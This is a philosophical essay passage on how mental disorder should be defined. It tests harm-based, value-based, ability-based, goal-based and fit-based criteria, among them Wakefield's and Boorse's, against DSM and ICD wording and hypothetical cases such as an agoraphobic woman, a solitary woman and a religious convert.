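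Wakefield and Conrad's *Does the harm component of the harmful dysfunction analysis need rethinking?* (2019) requires that the dysfunction cause harm "to the individual as evaluated by social values". The harm must therefore fall on the person who has the dysfunction. If Ruth embarrasses her family, the harm is to them and does not count. Critics worry about the words "as evaluated by social values".

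### How a society can make a trait harmful

A man with fused toes can walk and work as well as anyone. Suppose he moves to a town where people think fused toes are a mark of the devil and refuse to trade with him, and he becomes poor and lonely. His toes have not changed, but he is now worse off because of them, so Wakefield's definition seems to imply that he has a disorder, which would end if he moved back.

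Social values can also create a harm when nobody mistreats anyone. In a society that considers an unmarried life wasted, people may count Ruth as badly off because she has never wanted a husband, even if her neighbours are kind and she has no complaints. Unlike the man with fused toes, who has suffered a loss he would recognise himself, Ruth has lost something only by a standard she rejects.

The dysfunction requirement limits how many disorders disapproval can create. Suppose a town has 1,000 solitary people. In 100 of them, some mechanism for seeking company has failed, and 40 of those 100 suffer as a result. Wakefield would count 40 disorders. If employers then start turning solitary people away, all 1,000 suffer and his count rises to 100. The employers' disapproval has created 60 disorders, but none among the 900 people in whom nothing has failed. A theory with the same test of dysfunction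 but no harm clause would have counted all 100 from the start. So adding the clause can only reduce the count, and hostility can at most bring it back to what it would be without the clause.

This reassurance depends on doctors being able to tell which 100 people have the dysfunction. If they can't, they may take suffering as a sign of dysfunction, and then all 1,000 people the employers have made suffer will appear to have a disorder. Disapproval causes the most misdiagnosis through the harm clause when doctors use harm as a substitute for evidence of dysfunction.

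### Kendell's equal-treatment test

Kendell, who had criticised Szasz for assuming that illness requires a lesion, proposed in a 1975 paper that disease is a biological disadvantage. *Psychiatry and the Concept of Disease* (1976), a letter responding to the paper, gives his two measures of disadvantage as increased mortality and decreased fertility. *The Concept of Disease*, another letter about the paper, mentions that he excluded purely cultural factors. He did so by asking whether a person would still be worse off if others treated him as they treat one another.

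The man with fused toes would prosper if his neighbours treated him like anyone else, so by this test he has no disorder. Anna would still turn back at the door even if everyone accepted her. Ruth's case suggests that the test is better than the measures Kendell attached to it. If everyone accepted her, she would have nothing to complain of, but she might still have fewer children than other women, which is a disadvantage by Kendell's measures. Anna's fear may do little to shorten her life or reduce her fertility, so it might not count as harmful by those measures. The test seems to give better answers if "worse off" refers to suffering and frustrated wishes.

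Wakefield's counterexample is aphasia, the loss of language through damage to the brain. After a stroke, a man may be able to look after himself but be unable to put words in an order anyone understands. Nearly all his losses are in his dealings with other people. They stop asking his opinion, and he can't keep his job. If they could somehow treat him as they treat one another, following his directions and laughing at his jokes, he would be hardly worse off than before the stroke. Taken literally, the test would then rule out a disorder in his case too, although he plainly has one.

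Kendell's defenders could answer that people treat the man differently because they cannot understand him, not because they object to him, and that goodwill would not change this. The question could be narrowed to whether the person would still be worse off if nobody objected to the trait.

| Person | Worse off now? | If others treated them as they treat one another? | If nobody objected to the trait? |
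|---|---|---|---|
| Man with fused toes in the hostile town | Yes | No | No |
| Man with aphasia | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth, where employers turn her away | Yes | No | No |

Asking whether someone would still be worse off if nobody disapproved of them gives the right answer for aphasia, but not for every case. A man with a badly scarred face may be worse off only because strangers recoil from him, yet most people would still say that he has an injury. Nobody can observe what would happen without the disapproval, either. Ruth's relatives may insist that she would end up lonely whatever anyone thought of her, and no experiment could show them that they are mistaken.

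Disapproval can also keep causing harm after a person leaves those who expressed it. A woman who grew up among people who despised one of her traits may go on despising it after she moves to a city where nobody minds. She is still miserable even if we imagine that nobody else objects. To discount her misery, we would have to establish how she came to feel this way, which is harder than establishing how her neighbours treat her now.

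### "Properly disvalued"

In 2019, Russell Powell and Eric Scarffe proposed keeping the evolutionary half of Wakefield's definition and improving the value half. In the wording that Wakefield and Conrad quote, a condition is a disease only if it involves "a biological dysfunction that is, or would be, properly disvalued". The word "properly" allows for a whole town to be wrong. If the townspeople dislike a man's fused toes out of superstition, they do not disvalue the toes properly, so he does not have a disease, however poor the townspeople make him.

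This answers the objection about hostile societies, but it leaves open which disvaluing is proper. Ruth's relatives think theirs is. To refute them we would have to argue about what makes a good life, and Szasz complained that psychiatrists settle such arguments while presenting them as medical questions. Powell and Scarffe can reply that it is better to have the argument openly, and that it only arises once someone has found a dysfunction. As quoted, though, their definition doesn't say who has to be worse off. A dysfunction that made a man callous but left him cheerful might be properly disvalued for what it does to his family, so the definition could admit objections that Wakefield's phrase "to the individual" excludes.

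Wakefield and Conrad called the analysis a helpful contribution but accused Powell and Scarffe of misinterpretation. In this reply and a 2020 paper, they clarified the harm test. Boorse quotes the later paper as distinguishing disease from non-disease in viral infections by "the presence or absence of harmful symptoms". A test based on symptoms is harder for neighbours to manipulate, because their opinion of a man doesn't affect whether he has a fever. But Boorse finds that the clarified test still refers to social values, and he argues that Wakefield can avoid objections about cultural variation only by deleting every such reference.

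Wakefield could delete them and judge harm by what the person herself wants. By that standard, Anna is worse off and Ruth is not. But the standard is hard to apply to a man in a manic episode, who has never felt better and is spending his savings. We could appeal to what he will want when the episode is over, but we may be relying on his family to tell us what that is.

### Does medicine require harm at all?

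Boorse thinks the clause should go. Wakefield had argued that without one, Boorse's theory counts too many conditions as disorders. Boorse replies by looking at how doctors write. He lists five skin conditions that medical references for patients or doctors describe as harmless or benign:

- tinea versicolor, a yeast infection that leaves discoloured patches, usually on the chest and back;
- seborrheic keratoses, warty growths that most people eventually get;
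- common warts, about half of which disappear on their own;
- spider angiomas, which 10 to 15 per cent of healthy adults and young children have;
- cherry angiomas, like the one on Wakefield's abdomen.

All five appear in the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD), in chapters with "diseases" in their titles. Wakefield explains that doctors need codes to claim payment when a harmless condition becomes complicated, and he points out that the ICD also has a code for a completely normal birth. Boorse answers that births are in a chapter whose title does not mention disease, so the classifiers could separate diseases from other conditions when they wanted to. Dermatology textbooks, which are not used for billing, also call these conditions diseases or disorders.

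Boorse's other large group of examples is subclinical disease, which causes no symptoms the patient notices and no signs a doctor would find by examination or laboratory tests. Emphysema, which destroys the air spaces in the lungs, causes no obvious trouble until at least a third of the working lung tissue has stopped functioning. Pathologists find some emphysema in perhaps half the population, but in surveys of diagnosed patients the rate is 18 per 1,000 people. The usual form of type 1 diabetes becomes apparent only after the immune system has destroyed more than 90 per cent of the cells that make insulin. For many people the first sign of diseased coronary arteries is a fatal heart attack, and no doctor would say they were in perfect health a minute earlier.

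Wakefield tried to handle such cases by distinguishing a diseased part from a diseased person. Boorse finds no such distinction in medicine, where "there is a disease in your lung" and "you have a lung disease" mean the same. He adds that the distinction would not support a harm clause anyway, because whether a dysfunction affects a part or the whole organism is a factual matter, while Wakefield regards harm as a matter of values.

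Subclinical diseases are less of a problem for Wakefield's account than the red dots called cherry angiomas. He could count a raised risk of future harm as a harm, which would cover the failing pancreas and the clogged arteries but not a cherry angioma, which carries no such risk. Boorse's account seems better supported as a description of what doctors call a disease.

But requiring harm may still be a good rule for psychiatry. A diagnosis of cherry angioma doesn't make anyone take a patient's wishes less seriously. If a psychiatrist diagnoses Ruth with a disorder of sociability, though, her relatives may stop believing that she likes living alone. Boorse leaves room for such a rule. He says we can start with a value-free concept of disease and define narrower ones for particular purposes, such as harmful disease or disease that insurers should cover. If Ruth had a dysfunction that did her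 no harm, Boorse would call it a harmless disease, and Wakefield would say it was not a disorder.

Wakefield hoped to defend psychiatry against Szasz by showing that it shares its basic concept with the rest of medicine. Boorse concludes that if harmful dysfunction fits psychiatry but not medicine, psychiatry's standing as a medical specialty is in doubt.

### The definition in the manuals

The American Psychiatric Association included a general definition of mental disorder in DSM-III, the 1980 edition of its manual, produced under the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer. A disorder was a clinically significant pattern "typically associated with" distress or disability. The definition also required an inference that the person had a behavioural, psychological or biological dysfunction. A disturbance limited to a conflict between an individual and society "may or may not be commendable, but is not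 by itself a mental disorder".

The wording on harm has changed since then. In the 1987 revision, a pattern had to be associated with present distress or disability, or with a significantly increased risk of death, pain, disability or "an important loss of freedom". Counting risk would have answered Boorse's point about subclinical disease, at least for psychiatry. But if a government imprisons people for their political opinions, those opinions carry a high risk of a loss of freedom, and only the requirement of a dysfunction prevents dissidents from being diagnosed with a disorder.

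In 2013, DSM-5 dropped the reference to risk and returned to a looser link between disorder and harm, under which disorders are "usually associated with significant distress or disability". ICD-11, the World Health Organization's current classification, has a similar definition that also includes "usually". Read literally, both definitions are closer to Boorse's than to Wakefield's, because they require a disorder to reflect a dysfunction but not to cause harm.

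DSM-5 also keeps the exclusion for deviance and conflict with society. ICD-10, the edition before the current one, had a shorter version that ruled out "social deviance or conflict alone, without personal dysfunction". These clauses add little to the logic of the definitions, since requiring a dysfunction already excludes deviance without one. They are still useful as a warning, because a psychiatrist who wants to diagnose a dissident has to claim that something has gone wrong inside the dissident. But the psychiatrist can make that claim with little risk of being contradicted unless the manual gives a way to check it.

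### Distress or impairment

Clinicians diagnose people using a list of criteria for each condition, not the general definition. Many of these lists require that the symptoms cause "clinically significant distress or impairment in social, occupational, or other important areas of functioning". The American Psychiatric Association added this requirement to many diagnoses in its manual, the DSM, in 1994. The introduction to DSM-5 explains that the manual uses distress or disability to set the threshold for disorder because, without clear biological markers, it has not been possible to separate normal from pathological symptoms completely.

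Most of the lists require harm but have no separate entry for dysfunction. This roughly reverses the general definition, which requires dysfunction and treats harm as usual but not necessary. The doctors with 1,000 apparent patients are in the same situation.

Some criteria do test for dysfunction indirectly. Anna would probably be diagnosed with agoraphobia, which requires that her fear be out of proportion to the actual danger. Disproportionate fear is a reasonable sign that something has gone wrong, although she may have learned it in a normal way. Under DSM-5, the clinician must also consider the "sociocultural context".

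The most likely diagnosis for Ruth would be schizoid personality disorder. DSM-5 requires at least four of seven features, which include almost always choosing solitary activities, having no close friends outside the immediate family, and seeming indifferent to praise or criticism. If Ruth ignores her relatives' opinion of how she lives, a clinician might count that as a feature of the disorder. She would also have to meet the general criteria for a personality disorder, which include a lasting pattern of experience and behaviour that "deviates markedly from the expectations of the individual's culture". So this diagnosis requires deviance, even though deviance alone does not meet the general definition of mental disorder.

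The further requirement of distress or impairment would protect Ruth as long as she is content and holds a job. If employers turn her away for being odd, a clinician could record an impairment in occupational functioning, since the wording applies regardless of why she is out of work. If her relatives make her feel ashamed, the clinician could record distress. Kendell's question would exclude both, but it is not among the criteria.

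Requiring harm can also exclude a disorder that everyone recognises. In 1994 the requirement applied to Tourette's disorder, in which people have repeated involuntary movements and sounds (tics). A boy who had tics all day but was not bothered by them and did well at school could not be diagnosed. The American Psychiatric Association removed the requirement for Tourette's disorder in the revised text of 2000. Psychiatry therefore seems to recognise at least one disorder that can be harmless, like Boorse's example of warts.

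### Sexual interests, shame and injury to others

The manuals' most careful treatment of disapproval is in their chapters on sex. DSM-5 distinguishes a paraphilia from a paraphilic disorder. A paraphilia is, roughly, an intense and persistent sexual interest in something other than ordinary sexual activity with a physically mature, consenting partner. It becomes a disorder only if it causes the person distress or impairment, or if satisfying it has involved harm, or a risk of harm, to others.

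A man who is aroused by shoes, and whose wife doesn't mind, has a paraphilia but not a disorder. Wakefield intended the harm clause to produce this result. Suppose he then joins a church that condemns his interest, and he becomes wretched with guilt. He now seems to meet the distress criterion. A fact sheet that the American Psychiatric Association issued with DSM-5 requires personal distress, "not merely distress resulting from society's disapproval", which should exclude him. But the criteria for fetishistic disorder contain no such exception, and DSM-5's discussion of sexual masochism gives guilt and shame as examples of distress, so a clinician who read only the manual could reasonably diagnose him.

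ICD-11 includes the exception in the diagnostic requirements themselves. A diagnosis of paraphilic disorder involving only solitary behaviour or consenting partners requires either a significant risk of injury or death, or distress that is "not simply a consequence of rejection or feared rejection" by others. Similarly, distress "entirely related to moral judgments and disapproval" about sexual impulses or behaviour is not enough to diagnose compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, a lasting failure to control intense sexual urges.

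This is about as direct as an exclusion of disapproval could be, and it covers the person's own moral judgments as well as other people's. It can therefore exclude the woman who still despises herself in a city where nobody minds. It has two weaknesses:

- The word "entirely" sets a low bar for anyone who wants to make the diagnosis. If nine-tenths of a man's distress is guilt and the rest is worry about how much sleep he loses, his distress is not entirely moral.
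- The rule concerns distress, but impairment can also support the diagnosis. If the man's employer discovers his habits and dismisses him out of disgust, the rule does not clearly tell a clinician to ignore the lost job.

The diagnosis still requires a failure of control, which offers some protection, because a man who does what he likes and regrets it on religious grounds has not necessarily failed to control anything. But if he believes he should never masturbate and does it once a week, he could sincerely tell a doctor that he keeps losing control.

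Under the 1994 criteria, a man who had molested children and felt no distress about it arguably had no disorder unless his life was impaired. Many people found this absurd, and since 2000 acting on such urges has been enough for a diagnosis. The change counts harm to others, whereas Wakefield requires that the harm fall on the person with the dysfunction. It does not let in mere disapproval, because the children are injured whatever anyone thinks of the man. But injuring others does not show that a mechanism has failed in him, since burglars also harm others and that does not show a dysfunction in them.

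The evidence of dysfunction would have to come from the paraphilia itself, and DSM-5 defines a paraphilia by how it differs from ordinary sexual interest. Some unusual interests may well result from a failure of whatever evolved to direct sexual desire. Sexual interest in children is a strong candidate, since children cannot conceive. A sexual interest in shoes is harder to judge, because it could be a harmless by-product of the way desire normally forms. Under the criteria, both count as paraphilias because they are unusual, and harm then determines which is a disorder. An unusual interest and harm may therefore be enough for a diagnosis, even though the general definition of mental disorder also requires dysfunction.

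### Plans for the next manual

In January 2026 the American Psychiatric Association (APA) published five papers on the future of the DSM, which it announced in *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026). The remit of the committee behind them includes the definition of disorder. According to the APA's course for clinicians, *Future of the DSM* (2026), the committee's task is to follow scientific developments that could affect the "structure, definition, and criteria of disorders". For now, clinicians continue to use DSM-5's definition. The APA has set no strict timeline for a replacement, according to KIOS's *It's the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis* (2026), and it intends the next manual to be an online document that it can update often.

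One of the five papers directly concerns the harm clause. Its title, as Psychiatric Times (2026) lists it, asks whether functioning and quality of life are "essential elements of a complete psychiatric diagnosis". A future manual could record functioning separately from the diagnosis, as the World Health Organization already does with its classification of functioning and disability. A clinician could then no longer diagnose Ruth by noting that she had lost her job. But if nothing replaced the harm requirement, a clinician could also diagnose her while she was employed and content, simply because she had enough of the listed features.

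The four parts of the proposed model are contextual factors, diagnoses, biological factors including biomarkers, and features that cut across diagnoses (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Contextual factors could help people like Ruth if clinicians used them to record that the hardship came from her neighbours. Whether they would do so depends on the manual's instructions about what to record, and on whether its rules allow the entry to count against the diagnosis.

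Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee, told reporters that perhaps the most salient criticism of the DSM is that it does not refer to the causes of mental disorders. Better knowledge of causes could reduce the need to use harm as a substitute for evidence of dysfunction, but it would not remove the need for a theory of dysfunction. KIOS quotes Jennifer Havens, a child psychiatrist, on how much mental illness is caused by trauma, but a doctor who traced a patient's fear to trauma would still have to decide whether anything in the patient had failed.

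## Are there criteria that do without natural function?

A doctor would need to know the natural function of a woman's desire for company to decide whether something has failed in Ruth, and neither statistics nor evolutionary history gives a clear answer. Some philosophers and psychologists think psychiatry doesn't need that answer. They define disorder by what people value, what a person can do, or how well she fits her surroundings.

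Anna wants help and Ruth has done nothing drastic, so a harder case helps compare these views. Helen is a thirty-five-year-old accountant. Over six months she gives her savings of $60,000 to charity, resigns from her job and joins an austere religious order. Its members own nothing, get up at three in the morning to pray and see their families once a year. Helen says she has never been so sure of anything. Her parents and brother begged her not to go and think she has lost her mind.

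### Illness as a value judgment

Peter Sedgwick held that every judgment of illness is a value judgment, and argued that there are no illnesses in nature. An old man's thigh bone breaks as a leaf snaps from a twig in autumn, but we call the break an injury because we care whether he can walk. Similarly, we say that a fungus has blighted a field of potatoes because we want the potatoes, and we would call it a good crop if we were farming the fungus.

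This is a good reply to Szasz. If bodily and mental illness both depend on values, that is no reason to call only one of them a myth. Sedgwick was a socialist, and he worried that denying that mental illness exists would make it harder for patients to demand decent care.

Sedgwick's examples may prove less than he thought. We would probably have no word for poison if we didn't care about staying alive, but arsenic would kill us whatever we thought of it. In the same way, our values could explain why we are interested in broken bones and blocked arteries without being what makes them disorders. He also needs to separate illness from other things that people dislike, such as poverty and crime.

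On a pure value view, Helen is ill by her family's values and admirable by the order's, and neither side is missing a fact that would settle their disagreement.

The same feature makes it hard to criticise past diagnoses. To say that a diagnosis was wrong, we need a standard that it failed to meet, and on this view the only standard is somebody's values. Slaveholders in the 1850s thought it was bad for enslaved people to run away, and the physician who called running away a disease shared their values. We can say that those values were terrible, but not that he misapplied them.

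Defenders of the view can answer that we condemn slavery by our own standards and need nothing more to condemn the diagnosis. They can also point out that the enslaved people belonged to that society too, and did not think it was bad to escape. Or they can look for a false belief behind the diagnosis. If the physician thought that enslaved people were naturally contented unless something was wrong with them, he was mistaken about a fact, and a slaveholder who learned this might have had to withdraw the diagnosis by his own standards. But this last answer doesn't work against a slaveholder who knew that people wanted to be free and disapproved of it anyway.

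A defender could also hold that some value judgments are true and others false, so that a whole society can be wrong about what is bad. This allows for mistaken diagnoses, but we would have to settle what is really good for Helen before we could say whether she is ill, and her family and the order have been arguing about that.

### Being unable to do what one ordinarily does

The British philosopher and psychiatrist K. W. M. Fulford also thinks that illness involves values, but he starts with the patient's own experience. According to McKnight's summary in *On Defining Illness* (1998), Fulford holds that a person is ill when she cannot do something that she would normally "just get on and do", although nothing outside her prevents it. For example, a paralysed man intends to raise his arm but can't, and an alcoholic intends to stop drinking but can't. A man who can't raise his arm because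 someone is holding it down is not ill on this account.

This criterion separates Anna from Ruth. Anna sets out to leave the house and turns back though nobody is stopping her, whereas Ruth intends to stay in and does. We don't have to find out what fear evolved for, so Anna still counts as ill even if she learned her fear in a normal way, which was an awkward case for Wakefield.

In *Praxis makes perfect*, Fulford presents illness as a bridge between biological concepts of disease and social conceptions of health, and emphasises the logic of value terms. He argues in part that a value judgment sounds like a description when nearly everyone shares the value. "Heart disease" sounds factual because hardly anyone likes the pain of a heart attack, whereas a diagnosis based on solitude or religious fervour sounds like an opinion because people disagree about them. This explains why psychiatry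 seems more evaluative than the rest of medicine, even if every branch of medicine relies on values.

Fulford thinks values are subjective, and a student wondered whether this leaves a person free not to mind when her actions fail. *Must one disvalue a failure of ordinary doing in Fulford's account* (2020), a blog post, describes a child who tried something, failed and announced with delight, "I told you I couldn't do it!" The post suggests that trying to do something involves valuing it, although a person may value the failure for some other reason. It applies this to Henry, whose delusions that angels are present enrich his life. If these delusions sometimes leave him confused about what is real, he may be ill and still prefer to stay ill.

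Fulford's example of Simon is closer to Helen's case. Simon has what he takes to be a religious experience, though a psychiatrist might call it a delusion. He uses it to motivate himself and becomes more successful. Nothing he tries to do fails. Helen also did what she set out to do, which was to give away her savings and join an order, so by Fulford's definition she does not seem to be ill. It would be different if she had decided to keep half the money and then watched herself sign it away.

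The man in a manic episode is a problem for this approach because he does whatever he intends, and faster than usual. Fulford answers, with an idea he developed for delusions, that an action can also fail earlier, when something goes wrong with a person's reasons for acting. This probably covers the man who spends everything because he believes he is about to buy a bank. But Helen gave away her savings because she believed that God called her to poverty, and her brother will say that something has gone wrong with her reasons too. To answer him, we would have to judge her reasons and could no longer rely on whether she did what she set out to do.

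A smaller difficulty is deciding when someone "cannot" do something. A man may resolve every night to get up at six and go running, and never do it. Most people would call him lazy, but he may say "I just can't" as sincerely as the alcoholic does.

### Vital goals

The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt starts by defining health. In his view, a person is healthy if she is able, in standard circumstances, to reach her vital goals, the states of affairs she needs for at least a minimal degree of lasting happiness. These may differ from what she wants at the moment, which helps the definition deal with mania. A man in a manic episode may want to spend his savings tonight, but he will probably need the money and his marriage next year, and he can't protect either while the episode lasts.

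Nordenfelt judges health by a person's ability to learn as well as by the abilities they already have. So a man who can't read because he had no schooling is healthy, but a man who still can't read after ten years of lessons is unhealthy if he needs to read to be even minimally happy. Unlike Nordenfelt, Wakefield would have to check whether some capacity older than reading had failed in the second man.

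He also considers what a person is able to do rather than how she behaves. A nun who fasts could eat if she chose to, whereas a woman with anorexia may want to finish a meal and be unable to. Helen has given away her money, but she could leave the order, find work as an accountant and start saving again. As far as we can tell, she has lost no ability that she needs, so she is healthy.

Helen's family might reply that nobody who sees her parents only once a year stays happy for long, and that Helen's convictions have made her unable to come home. Both claims might be true. Nordenfelt's definition at least makes the first a question about Helen's happiness, and ten contented years in the convent would be evidence against that claim. But we would still have to decide how happy a person must be to count as minimally happy, and her family may set that level too high for any nun to reach.

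The phrase "standard circumstances" causes trouble too. If every job in Ruth's town requires constant company, she may be unable to earn a living there. She would then count as unhealthy if we treat the town as standard, but that judgement would depend partly on her neighbours' habits.

### Harms that nothing outside the person keeps going

Bernard Gert, an American philosopher, and the psychiatrist Charles Culver replace goals with a short list of harms that nearly everyone wants to avoid. It includes death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure. They call their concept "malady", and Brülde (2003), in *The Concept of Mental Disorder*, quotes their rough explanation of it as "any condition in which there is something wrong with the person". More exactly, a person has a malady if

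1. she has a condition other than her rational beliefs and desires;
2. because of it she is suffering one of the listed harms, or is at increased risk of doing so; and
3. the harm has no distinct sustaining cause.

A distinct sustaining cause is something separate from the person that keeps the harm going, so that the harm ends almost as soon as the cause is gone. A wrestler in a headlock is in pain, but he has a malady only if the pain continues well after his opponent lets go, for example if his neck still hurts the next morning.

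Gert and Culver ask only whether the harm would stop if something outside the person were removed. This test works well for the man whose neighbours shunned him for his fused toes. His troubles end when he leaves town, so the neighbours were the cause and he has no malady. The man with aphasia, whose case Kendell's test got wrong, has trouble wherever he goes, and so does Anna.

The result is more complicated for a woman who moved to a tolerant city but still despises herself for a trait that people at home condemned. Their disapproval caused her misery, but nobody in the city sustains it, so she counts as having a malady. This may be right, provided her doctor diagnoses the shame rather than the trait.

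Helen has lost a good deal of freedom and many pleasures, and no one is holding her in the convent, so the verdict depends on whether her beliefs and desires are rational. For Gert, it is irrational to want to suffer a harm without an adequate reason, and a reason is adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people would regard the benefit as worth the harm. Helen passes this test, since plenty of sensible people have thought a life of prayer worth its hardships. If she had instead founded a new religion with herself as its only member, and lived the same way for similar reasons, she might fail, because too few other people would rank the benefits as she does. In the most disputed cases, then, the result may depend on how many others share a person's ranking, even though the list of harms was supposed to make the test independent of local opinion.

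### Failing to get anywhere

In 2018, the American psychologists Colin DeYoung and Robert Krueger proposed a theory based on cybernetics, which DeYoung (2014) describes as the study of goal-directed systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat, for example, compares a room's temperature with a set value and turns the heating on or off. Similarly, a person acts, gets feedback on whether she is closer to her goal, and adjusts what she does.

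In *A cybernetic perspective on the nature of psychopathology*, DeYoung and Krueger define psychopathology as "persistent failure to move toward one's goals". The failure must result from the person's inability to come up with effective new goals, interpretations or strategies when her existing ones don't work.

Anna wants to see her friends, but her attempts to go out have failed. She could try another strategy, such as going out with her brother. She could reinterpret her racing heart as excitement rather than the start of a collapse. Or she could give up the goal of going out and find friends who like to visit. If she has managed none of these in ten years, her condition is psychopathology. If she couldn't see her friends because her husband had locked her in, that would not be psychopathology, because the obstacle would not be her own failure to find an alternative.

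DeYoung and Krueger hold that extreme traits raise the risk of psychopathology but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it. On almost any symptom scale, some people with high scores have none of the suffering or impairment we expect. Ruth could have the lowest sociability score in her town and still be well. Their theory is also easier to apply than Wakefield's, because it is easier to find out whether something has disrupted a person's pursuit of her goals than to prove why a trait evolved.

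The theory also implies that a callous man who gets everything he wants has no disorder. Hopwood and Schwaba (2018) report in *Connections to, Implications of, and Directions for a Cybernetic Theory of Psychopathology* that DeYoung and Krueger accept this and regard such a man as a matter for the law. Hopwood and Schwaba are generally enthusiastic about the theory but think that distress caused to others should remain a possible sign of disorder. They wonder whether a society might itself be a cybernetic system, with goals that some forms of psychopathology obstruct. Adding this to the theory would be dangerous, because if Ruth's town has the goal that every woman should marry, Ruth is obstructing it, and the theory would no longer protect her from being judged disordered.

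They also ask why a lack of power and privilege should not be a diagnostic marker, since poverty can block a person's goals. They hope such a marker would help people get the services they need. DeYoung and Krueger hold that society can help cause psychopathology but does not provide the criteria for it. Their view seems safer for someone like Ruth. If she became poor because employers disliked her, the marker would bring her closer to a diagnosis.

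### Whose goals, and how do we know them?

To apply the cybernetic theory to Helen, we need to know her goals. Suppose three people who know her describe her first year in the convent. She prays, works in the garden, sleeps five hours a night, and sometimes cries when her mother writes.

| Goal attributed to Helen | What the year amounts to | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A life of prayer and poverty (Helen) | Steady progress, with some sadness about the cost | No psychopathology |
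| Security and closeness to her family (her brother) | Movement away from both, with no attempt to change course | Probably psychopathology |
| Relief from guilt about her father's illness (an old friend) | No relief, and each failure leads to stricter fasting | Probably psychopathology |

Helen's behaviour is the same in every row. We can use the theory to work out what follows from each account of her goals, but not to decide which account is correct.

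Asking Helen may not reveal her goals. DeYoung says that many goals are not conscious, so she could be wrong about her own. *Frequently Asked Questions about the Cybernetic Dysfunction Theory*, by DeYoung and Krueger, includes the objection that a goal is a future state that people consciously value and are committed to working towards. DeYoung's broader use of the word is reasonable, since people often pursue things they wouldn't admit to. But it also means that Helen's brother can claim to know what she really wants, and she can't refute him just by denying it.

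Hopwood and Schwaba mention an alcoholic whose goal is to stay drunk and who achieves it. One of them also once obtained a court order to restrain a patient who violently insisted on coming off dialysis so that she could go home and have a drink. Coming off it would certainly have killed her. If she most wanted a drink, insisting on leaving the hospital was a good strategy, but if she most wanted to live, it was about to destroy her chance of doing so. Most of us feel sure that the second description is closer to the truth, but it is hard to tell how much of our confidence comes from evidence about her and how much from our own view of what is worth dying for.

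This reasoning risks being circular. Helen's brother discounts what she says about her goals because he thinks she is ill, and he thinks she is ill because she is failing to pursue the goals he believes she has. If he can use each claim to support the other, nothing Helen says can count against his view.

Fulford and Nordenfelt need similar information. For Fulford, we can't tell whether Anna has failed to do something unless we know that she intended to do it. If we thought she secretly wanted to stay at home, we would count turning back as a success. Nordenfelt needs to know what would make a particular person happy in the long run. Gert and Culver depend less on a person's goals, because their list of harms is the same for everyone, but they still need to know what Helen desires and why to judge whether the desire is rational.

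Sometimes we can find out enough. If Helen had visited the convent every summer for eight years, had once postponed joining to look after her father, and gave the same reasons in good moods and bad, her own account would be hard to doubt. If she had never mentioned religion until the week she stopped sleeping, we should be more careful, and we might learn a lot by waiting a few weeks. But some conversions are sudden, and a week-old goal can be sincere. Hopwood and Schwaba end their commentary by urging their field to concentrate on measurement, including measuring goals and distinguishing conscious from non-conscious processes. Until psychologists can do this reliably, goal-based criteria will work best for people like Anna, whose words, efforts and tears all point to the same goal.

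### A problem of fit

Autistic activists and writers developed the idea of neurodiversity in the 1990s. They argue that conditions such as autism are part of the normal variety of human minds, and that many of the difficulties that people with these conditions face come from a poor fit with their surroundings. An autistic man may be exhausted by noon in a bright open-plan office but do excellent work in a quiet room. On this account, we can't locate the problem without examining the office as well as the man.

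Arguments about physical disability support part of this. In *Introduction to Part I*, from a book on disability, health and law, Cohen summarises the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes's argument that disabled people can function well without functioning normally. Barnes points out that deafness does not in itself shorten life or reduce fertility, although Boorse wants to count it as a clear case of reduced function. Another contributor, Ani Satz, objects that health care favours typical ways of functioning, such as walking, over others, such as using a wheelchair, often without checking which works better. Barnes accepts that most physical disabilities involve pathology, so her argument shows only that a pathology need not make a life go badly.

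Helen fits in badly with her family but well in the convent. Someone who looks only at fit would probably conclude that she had found the right place and that nothing was wrong with her. The same conclusion seems natural for Ruth, who would have no trouble in a town that respected solitary people.

But a good fit can hide a disorder. A girl who is terrified of speaking may fit perfectly into a society that admires silent girls, and a man who hears threatening voices may find a sect that treats him as a prophet. Both could be suffering badly. Other problems, perhaps including Anna's, persist in every setting anyone has tried. A defender of the fit view can call this a mismatch with all available surroundings, but it is hard to see what that adds to saying that something is wrong with her.

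A mismatch also doesn't show whether the person or the surroundings should change. A left-handed boy is poorly matched to right-handed scissors, and a burglar to a town with laws against theft, yet we give the boy new scissors and expect the burglar to change. The American manual's definition of mental disorder, as *What Is Mental Disorder* quotes it, already excludes disturbances that lie only between an individual and society. Some neurodiversity advocates would welcome the conclusion that autism, if it is only such a mismatch, is not a disorder, though many autistic people rely on a diagnosis to get help.

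### Giving up the search for a natural line

Derek Bolton, a British philosopher and clinical psychologist, argued in 2008 that we should stop looking for a natural boundary between disorder and normality. If disorder meant the failure of an evolved function, he argued, every diagnosis would depend on a theory about why a mental trait evolved, and such theories are extremely hard to prove. He also argued that genes, upbringing and culture shape a mind together, so we can't isolate a purely natural mechanism. Like Richters and Hinshaw, he thinks people can develop the problems that bring them to clinics even when no evolved function has failed. Clinicians treat these people because they are distressed or can't manage their lives.

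Bolton would replace the search for a criterion with the practical question of which kinds of distress and disability health services should respond to. Patients, families, clinicians and the people who pay would all help answer it. Lilienfeld and Marino similarly advise asking who should get treatment, but Bolton's argument doesn't rely on their claim that people classify disorders by comparing them with a prototype.

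Some researchers already work without a boundary. The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology, or HiTOP, describes people's problems on continuous scales that run from typical to pathological levels. HiTOP's developers say in *Philosophical Considerations Around HiTOP* that they have not committed to a view on where the boundary of psychopathology lies, or even on whether it exists. Brülde thinks it very unlikely that there is a true definition of mental disorder, and doubts that any science needs one. In Brülde's view, a definition is useful if it helps us make better decisions, such as those about who should get publicly funded care. Even these decisions don't always require a definition, since people sometimes get sick leave after a bereavement although they have no disorder.

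Bolton's approach is persuasive when the question is whether to offer someone help. Anna is suffering and wants treatment, so a clinic has good reason to see her whether or not any mechanism has failed. Helen has asked for nothing, so on this approach a clinic has no obvious reason to contact her.

It is less reassuring when her parents ask a hospital to detain her. As Brülde notes, compulsory treatment requires a mental disorder and usually something else, such as danger to the patient or others, or an inability to make her own decision. Helen's lawyer can now argue that she has no disorder, and if the hospital accepts this, it need not consider the other conditions. If we drop the requirement of a disorder because disorder has no natural boundary, her lawyer loses that argument. If we keep it and let patients, families and clinicians negotiate what counts as a disorder, Helen's parents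 will have a say in whether she has one.
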